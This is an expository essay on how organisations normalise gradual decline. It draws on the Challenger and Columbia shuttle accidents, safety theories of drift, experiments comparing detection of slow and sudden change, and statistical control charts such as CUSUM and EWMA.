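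Some engineers doubted the design before any shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close more tightly. Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre that managed the boosters, objected in memos in 1978 and 1979, warning in the first of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change.

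The first damage in flight came on the second mission, in November 1981, when gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next launch. Thiokol traced the damage to a narrow jet of gas that came through small holes in the putty shielding the rings.

Thiokol then produced the argument for accepting the damage. It calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage held against 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), far more than the pressure inside a firing booster. If both figures were right, erosion could not break the seal. But the calculation assumed that the primary ring had already sealed when the jet hit it.

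In early 1984, after a flight came back with more damage, the top-level review approved the next launch while accepting that some erosion might occur. Vaughan describes a cycle that NASA repeated, in which a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. In each round, the standard for acceptable damage came from the round before, much like a shifting baseline, but here the process was documented.

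| Launch | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | Did not report it to the next top-level review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted that erosion might recur |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot behind primary rings, and the first sign of heat on a secondary ring | Accepted the risk, partly because such cold was unlikely to return |
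| April 1985 | A primary ring that had never sealed, with 0.171 inches of erosion, and 0.032 inches on the secondary ring | Imposed a launch constraint and waived it for every later flight |

The April 1985 damage was nearly twice the supposed maximum. It occurred in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle meets the booster, but Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut on the Presidential Commission, pointed out that it also cast doubt on the calculation for the joints between segments. Managers had instead concluded that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal the bad ring, so they raised the pressure. Yet NASA and Thiokol both knew that higher test pressure blew more holes in the putty. Damage or signs of heat had appeared in the nozzle joints on 12% of flights at the original test pressure, 56% after a first increase and 88% after a second.

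A launch constraint meant that someone had to solve a problem, or give good reason to think it would not recur, before the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall and both imposed and waived the constraint, told the Commission that the reviews checked whether new observations were still "within our experience base". That base included the damage found on earlier flights, so it grew with each damaged ring.

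On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a very cold morning, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 °F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) describes the telephone conference that followed, which involved 34 people in three places. Mulloy challenged the recommendation by repeating Thiokol's own reasons for approving earlier flights. The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe, and they lacked the data. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, voted without the engineers and reversed the advice. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke, and the launch went ahead with the rings at about 31 °F.

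### How the risk came to look normal

Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's 1996 book, reports that she found no broken rules and nobody who took a risk they understood to be deadly. In her account, the managers conformed to what had become normal at NASA. This contradicts the popular explanation of the launch, that managers under pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives.

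Vaughan, in *System Effects*, names three causes that worked together. The first is the pattern of the warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage often came before one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some looked weak because their circumstances, like the cold of January 1985, seemed unlikely to recur. Others came so often that they became routine. The second cause is what she calls the culture of production, in which schedules and budgets made it hard to stop for a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The third is *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's structure keeps the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is.

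Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the ring problem and its history, but the Presidential Commission found that the people who made the launch decision didn't know the problem's recent history or Thiokol's original advice. Structural secrecy may explain part of this apparent disagreement, since detail was lost as information moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, two weeks after Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis so far, the top-level review received a single reference to the damage, which called it acceptable. Engineers and middle managers therefore saw the decline and accepted it, while senior officials accepted a summary of it.

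### Foam on Columbia's fuel tank

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home two weeks later, killing all seven people on board. NASA's specifications required the tank to shed practically no debris, but foam came off on most flights. After the first shuttle flight, in 1981, more than 300 heat shield tiles had to be replaced.

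The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that large pieces of foam had broken off the same ramp on the shuttle's fuel tank seven times. After the first loss, in 1983, managers closed the case once technicians had repaired the damaged tiles, without correcting the cause. After the third, in 1992, one office closed its file by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". NASA came to class foam strikes as "in-family", its term for problems it had met before and believed it understood. Three months before Columbia's last launch, foam from the ramp damaged another shuttle's booster. A photo working group recommended classing the loss as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it before the next flight. Managers gave it a lower status, and the deadline for a report slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

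The Board concluded that the foam and the rings had followed the same pattern, and compared NASA's engineering experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger departures from the design. This conclusion is not fully independent confirmation of Vaughan's account, because she worked on the Board's staff as a researcher and writer.

NASA did not notice the fourth and fifth foam losses until the Board had it review old pictures after the accident. Only 72 of the 113 missions had pictures good enough to show the ramp. If the ramp shed foam equally often on the other 41, about four more losses went unseen. The Board also found no record of engineers growing alarmed, as they had before the Challenger accident. People who overlooked a loss cannot have accepted it, so the Columbia case supports this view less clearly.

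In both programmes, managers treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was harmless, but a short run of safe returns is weak evidence. If the risk of disaster had been one in ten on every launch, a run of 24 safe launches, as there was before Challenger, would still happen about 8% of the time. Before Columbia, NASA knew of four foam losses from the ramp that had ended safely. Even if each loss had carried a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle, four safe outcomes in a row would happen about 6% of the time.

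### Rasmussen's boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offers a more general model of how organisations get into this position. He pictures everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second, the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Management rewards the variations that save money, and staff prefer those that save effort. Together, these pressures push the work away from the first two edges and towards the third.

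People feel the cost and the workload every day, but they can't see exactly where the work stops being safe. That point also depends on what others do. In a ferry company, it may depend on separate departments' decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and harbour procedures. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, where many such decisions, each an attempt to work efficiently, together made the accident possible.

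Extra safeguards can make the edge even harder to see. If a crew performs a task 50 times a year with two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times, both will fail together about once in 200 years. If the crew stops using one of them, it can expect an accident about every two years, but there is a 60% chance that the first year will pass without one. In that case, the crew will have saved time and seen no harm. For this reason, Rasmussen expects layered safeguards to decay when cost pressure dominates. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of his model that reproduced the movement towards danger. The pressures he describes are therefore enough to produce it, though a simulation can't show how often they do in real companies.

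### Practical drift and drift into failure

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He calls the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure *practical drift*. Each unit adjusts the rules to suit its own work, which causes no trouble as long as the units rarely depend on one another. The helicopter crews, for example, routinely entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had made their first sweep of it. When an unusual event brings the units together, each assumes that the others are still following the original rules. Snook shows that individually sensible local habits can be dangerous in combination, even without strong cost pressure.

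Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, extended the idea to whole industries in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his cases is an Alaska Airlines flight that crashed in 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a screw that moved part of the tail wore out. The interval between greasings of the screw had increased in steps from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550. Each extension looked small next to the previous interval, and the aircraft kept flying safely. Dekker emphasises that regulators, maintenance review boards and other bodies meant to provide protection take part in the drift. They judge each proposal against current practice, and their approval makes the new practice legitimate.

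In all these accounts, practice or the standard drifts, but the readings themselves need not change slowly. In the Challenger case, the deepest erosion on any ring between booster segments dates from the second shuttle flight, and the jumps in nozzle damage followed deliberate changes in test pressure. Gradual change could still matter, because a committee may accept a small step beyond its last approval when it would have refused the whole change at once. That is plausible, but historical cases can't show what the committee would have done if it had faced the whole change.

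### Judging drift after the accident

Investigators usually look for drift after an accident, when they already know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who learn how an episode turned out rate that outcome as more likely than people who don't know it do. Macrae (2014), in *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters*, notes that inquiries after such disasters often list many early warnings that professionals missed, misunderstood or discounted. Investigators use their knowledge of the outcome to decide which warnings to list.

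Inquiries also examine only organisations in which something went wrong, so in the terms of signal detection theory they can count hits but not false alarms. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose that 30% of organisations let their standards slip, and that over ten years 1% of these have a disaster, compared with 0.2% of the rest. Inquiries would then find slipping standards behind about two-thirds of disasters. Yet 99% of the organisations whose standards slipped would have had no disaster, so an alarm based on slippage would nearly always seem false.

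The cases that Vaughan, Snook and Dekker made famous all start from a disaster, so studying organisations without accidents would help to fill this gap. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers at Berkeley observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that ran dangerous operations with few accidents. They studied how these organisations stayed safe but did not measure how far practice had moved from the rules or whether that predicted trouble.

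Defenders of the view have three good replies. The first is that some warnings were written down beforehand. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill people, and that it would then be a toss-up whether the joint held. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recalls a report she delivered to NASA in 1990 that warned about both the foam and the heat-shield tiles. It put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight. That risk estimate is the closest thing in either case to a measure that warned of trouble, but it did not track how NASA's standards had changed. At that rate, the chance of such a loss over the roughly 75 flights up to Columbia's last was only about 7%. We also don't know how many equally alarming memos concerned parts that never failed.

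Vaughan and the Board also tried to reconstruct what people knew at each decision. The Board rejects the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, which it says is possible only in hindsight, because a player of that game knows that death may be imminent. This approach makes their histories fairer to the people in them, but it doesn't supply the missing cases.

The third reply compares decisions within NASA. The agency stopped flying, sometimes for months, over problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as cracked fuel lines and faulty wiring, so indifference to safety can't explain why it kept flying with damaged rings. But the comparison also fits the view that people respond to the strength of the evidence, because NASA stopped when the evidence was strong and kept flying when it was ambiguous. The normalization account adds that once officials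 had accepted the damage, the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted to stop.

### What better detection would change

If organisations accept the declines they see, better detection alone will change little. A committee that already knows its error rate has doubled can respond to a clearer chart by raising the acceptable limit. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* reports that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for a fuller assessment.

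NASA's history between the Challenger and Columbia accidents seems to be an imperfect test of this prediction. According to Vaughan, the agency set up data systems and trend analysis after Challenger to follow anomalies over time, and Columbia was still lost. But the Board found that by 2003 NASA had no systematic procedure for monitoring trends and took surprisingly long to assemble trend data, so better detection may have failed because NASA did not keep it going.

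The Challenger record also suggests that a better analysis could have mattered. The Presidential Commission lists the joint temperature and damage for every launch. Of the 23 earlier launches whose boosters NASA recovered, four took place below 65 °F, and all four had damage or signs of heat in the joints between segments. Only three of the 19 warmer launches did. If temperature made no difference, all four cold launches would be among the seven affected ones only about once in 250 times by chance. The higher test pressure doesn't explain the pattern, because among the 15 launches that used it, all four cold launches were affected and only two of the 11 warmer ones were. It is easier to choose 65 °F as the dividing line after the accident, but the engineers were already arguing about cold the night before the launch, and this comparison would have given them some of the numbers they lacked.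 It might not have persuaded the managers, who had other reasons to launch.

The remedies specific to this view concern who sets the limit and who may change it. Rasmussen recommends finding the boundary of safe operation and making it visible to the people working near it. The Commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority. NASA created an office without that authority, and the activities that local safety offices oversaw still funded them.

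In the office that handles 500 cases a week, managers might agree at the start to investigate whenever the error rate averages more than 3% over five weeks. When the average passes 3%, they can investigate, or decide that the new forms explain the errors and raise the limit to 3.5%. A permanent log of every change, starting with the original 3%, would let a newcomer see how far the limit had moved. The limit would be harder to move if the decision belonged to someone who doesn't answer for the office's output. Researchers could test whether the number of such changes predicts trouble by studying ordinary offices, without waiting for a disaster.

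## Is slowness itself the obstacle, or only weak evidence?

People who report a drift later than a jump of the same size may be responding reasonably to weak evidence, not failing to see slow change. In a drift, the readings stay close to where they started for months. Slowness is itself an obstacle only if people do worse with a drift than with a jump that provides the same total evidence.

### What counts as the same evidence

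Suppose an observer knows the old error rate and knows what shape of change to look for. If a change has moved the expected level of reading number i by δᵢ standard deviations, and the noise is independent, the best possible sensitivity over n readings is

d′ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Over the first 20 weeks of the drift, the expected error rate climbs from 0.08 to 1.6 standard deviations above the old level, which gives a d′ of about 4.3. (The fitted slope alone gave 2.1 because it doesn't use the old rate.) A jump from 2% to 2.6% in week 1 gives the same d′ over 20 weeks. The fair comparison for a drift that reaches 3% by week 20 is therefore a jump to 2.6%. Comparing the drift with a jump to 3% or 4% would make people look worse at noticing slow change than they are.

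The evidence still accumulates at different rates in the two records. By week 10, half of the total evidence for the jump is available but only 13% of that for the drift, so even a perfect observer would report the drift later. An experimenter can account for this by asking for a single judgment at the end of the record, or by comparing each person's delay with that of a statistical detector given the same readings.

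### Steps and ramps on a moving bar

Aviation engineers studied this question in the 1970s, when automatic landing systems were turning pilots into monitors. They call a sudden failure a step and a gradual one a ramp. Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, proposed that a monitor first predicts the next reading from the earlier ones, then adds up the prediction errors and reports a failure when the total reaches a limit. Such a monitor can notice a gradual failure because small errors in the same direction eventually add up to the limit.

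In a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, Gai (1975) tested this on two graduate students. Each watched a bar that wandered at random above and below a fixed zero line. About four seconds into every trial, the bar's average position began to shift up or down, and the student pressed one of two buttons to say which way. In one session, the average moved by 0.5 to 3 standard deviations of the noise and stayed there, with each shift spread over one second so that the students could not simply react to a jump. In another session, the average kept moving, by between 1/12 and 1/2 of a standard deviation per second, until the student answered.

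If people detect changes by adding up deviations over time, they should report a step when its size multiplied by the delay reaches a fixed total. A ramp's deviation grows over time, so its total is the rate of movement multiplied by half the square of the delay. The table gives the average delays and the resulting totals.

| Failure, in standard deviations of the noise | Student A.C.: delay | A.C.: total deviation | Student B.C.: delay | B.C.: total deviation |
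|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.5 | 20.9 s | 10.5 | 17.0 s | 8.5 |
| Step of 1 | 11.5 s | 11.5 | 7.5 s | 7.5 |
| Step of 2 | 5.2 s | 10.3 | 4.2 s | 8.4 |
| Step of 3 | 4.2 s | 12.5 | 3.1 s | 9.3 |
| Ramp of 1/12 per second | 12.3 s | 6.8 | 13.2 s | 7.9 |
| Ramp of 1/6 per second | 9.2 s | 7.5 | 9.9 s | 8.5 |
| Ramp of 1/3 per second | 6.8 s | 7.9 | 7.1 s | 9.2 |
| Ramp of 1/2 per second | 5.3 s | 7.4 | 5.7 s | 8.4 |

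B.C. reported ramps and steps after about the same total deviation, on average 8.5 for ramps and 8.4 for steps. A.C. reported ramps after about a third less deviation than steps. Gai does not make this comparison, but one model with the same settings fitted both kinds of failure well.

The formula above squares each deviation, so total deviation isn't quite the evidence it measures. Even with squared deviations, neither student needed more evidence to notice the slowest ramp than to notice a comparable step. The ramp had moved the average by about one standard deviation when the students reported it, so the natural comparison is the step of that size. For A.C., the squared deviations added up over the delay come to about 5 for the ramp and 11.5 for the step. For B.C., they come to about 6.6 for the ramp and 7.5 for the step.

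This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a matched test, and it favours the view that people read noisy data about as well as the data allow. But the result comes from two people in Gai's laboratory who knew decision theory. The ramps came in the last of three sessions, after 320 trials with steps, so practice may explain why A.C. did better on the ramps. Each trial also lasted only seconds, and the students knew that a failure was coming.

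The zero line stayed on the screen, so the students could always see the original baseline. The experiment therefore could not test what happens when the baseline moves with the readings.

Another session shows how much delay depends on the observer's criterion for reporting a change. Gai gave the students the same steps but ended every trial after ten seconds, and they knew the failure had to come before then. A.C. now reported the smallest step after 4.4 seconds instead of 20.9. The cut-off exaggerates the gain, because it left only about six seconds after each failure. Still, Gai could fit the results by assuming that the students grew readier to report as time ran out. A long delay in reporting a slow change is therefore weak evidence that the observer couldn't see it.

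### Instruments that fail during a landing

Gai also had two people, one of them a former Air Force pilot, monitor the instruments of a simulated Boeing 707 during automatic landings. On most runs either the airspeed indicator or the glide slope indicator, which shows the aircraft's height relative to its approach path, developed an error. In the first set of runs the full error appeared almost immediately. In the second set it built up gradually, reaching about 63% of its full size in 20 seconds.

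Delays on the airspeed indicator were much longer with the slower onset. For one observer, the average delay rose from 20.8 to 62.4 seconds for the smallest error and from 6.3 to 20.2 seconds for the largest. Gai attributes the increase mainly to the slower onset. If the airspeed errors were the same size in both sets and this observer simply added up deviations, the delays with the slower onset should have been about 38 and 18 seconds. That is close to the observed delay for the largest error but about 24 seconds too short for the smallest.

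Slowness itself could have caused those extra seconds. However, Gai also made the random disturbances ten times slower in the second set. Slower disturbances have stronger serial dependence, which gives a careful observer a reason to wait. Because Gai changed two things at once in the landing runs and had to alter a setting of the model to fit them, the runs can't show which change caused the delay.

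Curry and Gai judged that operators who are short of information have more trouble with continuous failures than with discrete ones, according to a review by MITRE, a US research organisation. One would also expect this if continuous failures simply provide less evidence.

### The same signals in random or slow order

Another way to match the evidence is to show people identical signals in different orders. Gordon, Marom and Brenner (2019), in *Visual detection of time-varying signals*, asked 16 observers whether they could see a faint dark spot on a speckled background. Each observer did three sessions of 500 trials. The spot's strength covered the same range in every session, but it jumped at random in one, changed gradually in another, and changed more gradually still in the third.

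Slow change did not make the spot harder to see. Neither the strength at which observers saw it half of the time nor the share of spots they reported shifted consistently between sessions. Their answers followed the spot's strength somewhat more closely when it changed slowly. Gordon and colleagues explain this by a habit of repeating the previous answer, which is usually still right when successive signals are similar.

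The habit was strongest when people answered quickly and nearly disappeared when they took longer. Gai had found something similar in a separate experiment in which the signal grew stronger with each presentation. This order did not change sensitivity, but observers tended to repeat their last decision even if it was wrong, and their first decision, made when the signal was weakest, influenced later ones.

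A monitor who begins by judging a process to be fine might keep saying so for the same reason. The monitor would then be slow to change their answer, and taking more time over each judgment might reduce this lag. This inference is loose, because the observers in these experiments judged whether a signal was present, not whether anything had changed. The experiments do count against one possible extension of the change blindness findings, the idea that a signal is harder to see merely because it appears gradually.

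### Misconduct that worsens by degrees

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on gradual and sudden change in conduct. In the first experiment, 76 people saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money in it, and decided whether to approve the estimate. The jar always held about $10. In one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. In the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

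The people who had watched the estimates rise gradually approved 52% of the $14 estimates, compared with 24% in the other group. In a second experiment with 74 people, the two groups approved 43% and 12% over the first two rounds with $14 estimates. Participants then estimated the money themselves and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise estimated $11.14 on average, and the others estimated $10.23.

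At face value, this is a small example of a shifting baseline. The people in the gradual group had come to see the jar as fuller, though not as full as a $14 jar. But the two groups had seen different evidence. By the time the estimates reached $14, the gradual group had already seen nine inflated ones, so it had more evidence of cheating. It had less information about what $10 in pennies looks like, because the other group had just seen ten accurate estimates and could use them as a standard.

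The payments also make approvals hard to interpret. Approvers earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but each approval had a 10% chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate that was more than 10% off therefore earned 56 cents, against an expected penalty of 50 cents. Someone who knew the estimate was inflated could still approve it without expecting to lose money, so approval doesn't mean they failed to notice.

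Later events weaken the paper more than these objections do. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website that documents the sources of data in papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The experiments should therefore count for almost nothing on either side of the question.

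*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites Welsh and colleagues (2015) for the suggestion that gradual change makes it easier for people to excuse dishonesty. People can excuse a change in conduct that they have noticed, so this suggestion bears more on the normalization of deviance than on whether drift is hard to see.

### Choices whose odds change one point at a time

In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022), 525 people chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 250 points, and the other paid either 500 points or nothing. In one condition, the chance of getting 500 fell by one percentage point per trial, from 100% to almost zero. In another it rose by one point per trial, and in a third it stayed at 50%. Some participants saw only the outcome of the button they pressed, and others saw the outcomes of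 both.

After trial 50, the better choice was the safe button when the odds were falling and the risky one when they were rising. In the second half, people who saw both outcomes made the better choice 64% of the time when the odds were falling, but only 52% when they were rising. For people who saw only their own outcomes, the figures were 67% and 44%. When the odds were rising, the share of better choices didn't pass 50% until after trial 75.

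The evidence was available earlier than that. Someone who averaged the last 20 outcomes of the risky button would, on average, have found it the better bet from about trial 60. For people who saw both outcomes, the falling and rising conditions are mirror images with the same amount of evidence of change, so neither slowness nor weak data can explain the difference between them. Part of that difference probably comes from a general preference for the sure thing. When the odds never changed and both buttons were worth the same, people who saw both outcomes still chose the risky one only 44% of the time.

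The experiment had no group for whom the odds changed suddenly, so it can't show whether a gradual change is harder to act on than an abrupt one. It does show that many people can follow a steady deterioration. In the falling condition, the share of people who chose the risky button stayed close to the button's chance of paying out for most of the session.

Konstantinidis and colleagues also fitted three models of learning and memory to the choices. In all three, people whose choices depended more on recent outcomes adapted better in both directions. The choices only required people to know which button was better now, not whether it had got worse, so this result doesn't clearly support a moving baseline. System neglect doesn't easily explain the pattern either, since the noise and the rate of change were the same in both directions.

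### A test that would separate the views

None of these experiments has people decide whether a process has changed when some processes haven't, and compares drifts with jumps for which the evidence is equally strong. An experiment could easily do this by showing participants 30 readings from a stable process and then 12 more, and telling them that any change would begin at reading 31. A third of the records would stay stable, a third would drift upward by 0.08 standard deviations per reading, and a third would jump at once by 0.59 standard deviations. The evidence would be matched because an ideal observer would have a d′ of about 2 for either change.

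Half of the participants would see each reading alone, and half would see a chart that kept the whole record on screen. Everyone would know how often changes occur, and nobody would get paid for overlooking one. The experimenters would then calculate d′ and the criterion for drifts and jumps separately. The views make different predictions:

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Slow change escapes attention | Lower d′ for drifts than for jumps, mostly when readings appear one at a time |
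| People read trends about as well as the data allow | The same d′ for both, a little under 2 |
| People misjudge how likely change is | Too many or too few alarms, depending on the noise and the stated rate of change, with drifts and jumps affected alike |
| The baseline moves with the data | Lower d′ for drifts without a chart, and a gap that widens as the drift goes on |

In records this short, a moving baseline and a lack of attention would produce similar results. A longer experiment could distinguish them by spreading the drift over 60 readings and keeping the first five on screen for some participants. Those five readings should close most of the gap if the baseline is the problem, but they should help much less than a reminder to look if people miss drift because nothing draws their attention to the number.

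The fifth view, that organisations see decline and accept it, needs a different test. Groups would agree on a limit, watch the readings pass it, and then choose between raising the limit and taking a penalty for stopping. If gradual drift wears standards down, groups should raise the limit more often when the readings pass it in small steps than when they pass it by the same final amount in one jump, even though every member knows the exact readings.

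## Do charts and statistical alarms solve the problem?

A person who sees one reading at a time has to remember the earlier ones and judge how much noise to expect. A chart shows the earlier readings, so nobody has to remember them, and a statistical alarm leaves much less to judgment because someone sets its rule before the readings arrive. Factories have used *control charts* since the 1920s. These compare readings with a fixed baseline and raise an alarm when the difference is too large. The main kinds differ in how much they use older readings, which greatly affects how well they detect drift.

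### Three control charts

The oldest kind is the Shewhart chart, named after the statistician Walter Shewhart. Someone estimates the baseline and the standard deviation from a period when the process was stable, then draws lines three standard deviations above and below the baseline. Any reading outside the lines triggers an alarm. In the 500-case system, the upper line would be at about 3.9%, so a week would need at least 20 errors to cross it. Each week is checked separately, so ten weeks in a row just under the upper line would not trigger an alarm.

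The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. Each reading is first converted into z, its distance above the baseline in standard deviations. The total C then follows the rule

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and there is an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k comes off every reading, so in a stable process the total keeps sinking back to zero. If the process has got worse by more than k, the total tends to climb. A second total does the same for changes in the other direction. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, advises setting k at half the shift one wants to catch. For a shift of one standard deviation that makes k 0.5, and the chapter pairs this with an h of 5.

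The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, blends each new reading x into an average of the past:

new average = old average + λ (x − old average)

With λ at 0.2, the latest reading gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, and older readings progressively less. An alarm sounds when the average is too far from the baseline. For this λ, a limit of about 0.98 standard deviations gives the same false-alarm rate as the CUSUM above.

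The moving baseline in the model of shifting standards follows the same formula as the average in an EWMA chart. The chart can still detect drift because it compares that average with a fixed line.

Statisticians describe a chart by its average run length, the number of readings it takes on average to raise an alarm. For a stable process this is the time between false alarms, so it should be long. After a change it is the detection delay, so it should be short. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these figures for step changes:

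| Size of step, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The Shewhart chart detects a big jump slightly faster than CUSUM and EWMA charts do, but it takes far longer to detect a small one. Extra rules can make it more sensitive, such as an alarm after seven readings in a row on the same side of the baseline, but they also cause many more false alarms. Many people use the Shewhart chart anyway. According to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010), CUSUM and EWMA charts had not caught on widely because they are harder to use.

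More elaborate versions don't seem to help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) tested charts that average the readings two or three times and concluded they were not worth the effort. A plain EWMA with a suitable λ gave the same false-alarm rate and detected changes sooner when the process had first been stable for a while.

### The 500-case system on a chart

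None of these figures are for drift. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, the documentation for a statistics program, recommends the CUSUM for gradual drift, and the 500-case system shows how much it gains there. The error rate rises by 0.08 standard deviations a week, so it takes until week 7 to exceed the allowance of 0.5. With noise left out, the total then grows like this:

| Week | Error rate | z | z − 0.5 | Running total C |
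|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.30% | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.35% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2.50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| 14 | 2.70% | 1.12 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 2.80% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| 17 | 2.85% | 1.36 | 0.86 | 5.04 |

The total passes 5 in week 17, the same week the noise-free EWMA crosses its limit. A noise-free Shewhart chart would not signal until week 38, when the reading reaches three standard deviations above the baseline.

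Noise makes all of these dates earlier, because a few high readings can start the total climbing early or put a single week over the line. The approximate results below come from calculating the probabilities week by week, assuming normal noise of constant size.

| | Half of such drifts caught by | Nine in ten caught by | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | Week 22 (3.1%) | Week 30 (3.5%) | One in 370 weeks, or 7 years |
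| CUSUM chart | Week 15 (2.75%) | Week 20 (3.0%) | One in 465 weeks, or 9 years |

So the CUSUM typically signals about seven weeks sooner, and about ten weeks sooner in unlucky cases, with fewer false alarms. The false-alarm figures are average gaps, so a false alarm can still come early. In a stable office, the Shewhart chart has about a 13% chance of giving a false alarm in any given year.

Real error counts have a longer upper tail than normally distributed noise, and they vary more as the rate rises. A Shewhart chart of these counts would catch half of the drifts by about week 19, but it would also give a false alarm for a high count about every six years, compared with every 14 years if the noise were normal.

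The CUSUM also does better than the regression, which misses about half of such drifts after 20 weeks. It does better because it takes the old rate of 2% as given, so much of its advantage depends on that rate being correct.

A CUSUM alarm is better at showing that a change has occurred than at showing how large it is. The textbook formula estimates the present level by adding σ(k + C/N) to the baseline, where C is the running total and N is the number of readings since that total was last zero. In week 17 this gives about 2.6%, although the rate has reached 2.85%. The formula assumes a single jump, so for drift it gives roughly the average since week 7, and a manager who relies on it will underestimate the problem.

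### Watching a record build up

Most people who monitor a process have a chart of the data but no formal alarm, so it matters how the chart presents the data. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, showed 1,620 people bars representing a company's average monthly pay over four years. Pay rose steadily, fell steadily or stayed level. One group saw all the bars at once, another clicked through the months with the earlier bars left on screen, and a third clicked through seeing only the latest bar. Everyone then predicted the next month's pay and estimated the average for the whole period.

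People who watched pay rise month by month, with the earlier bars still visible, forecast about £245 more than those who saw the finished chart. Their forecasts were more accurate, since all three groups, including one that saw only one bar at a time, guessed too low. But they also put the average for the whole period about £170 higher, which is about a third of the gap between the true average of £3,500 and the last month's pay of about £4,020. The group that saw one bar at a time was off by nearly as much. Among people who saw the whole chart at once, the direction of the trend made no detectable difference to their estimate of the average.

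This is some of the most direct evidence that people's sense of what is normal shifts with the data. It also suggests that a visible history is not enough, because the group that could see all the bars still remembered the past as more like the present than it was. People may therefore keep a more accurate baseline if they open a chart fresh every few months than if they watch it fill up week by week.

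The experiment has clear limits. Participants did not have to decide whether anything had changed, and the trend was so obvious that deciding would have been easy. Each month's rise was nearly seven times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with 0.08 times in the 500-case system. Participants also saw the whole series within minutes. When the researchers added a final month that returned to the average, the differences between the displays disappeared.

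### Smoothed lines

Many charts add a line that averages recent readings. Stein, Jacobson and Chevalier (2023), in *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data*, tested the line that news sites used for COVID-19 cases, where each day's point is the average of the last seven days. They collected 999 submissions from people who each looked at up to ten charts of real case numbers, shown as daily bars, a smoothed line or both.

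The share of trials in which people said that cases were going up or down, rather than neither, was 9 percentage points higher with the line present. The share in which they reported a repeating pattern was 23 points higher with the bars present, probably because many places report few cases at weekends. So the line does what its designers intended. It hides a distracting weekly pattern and makes people more likely to report a trend.

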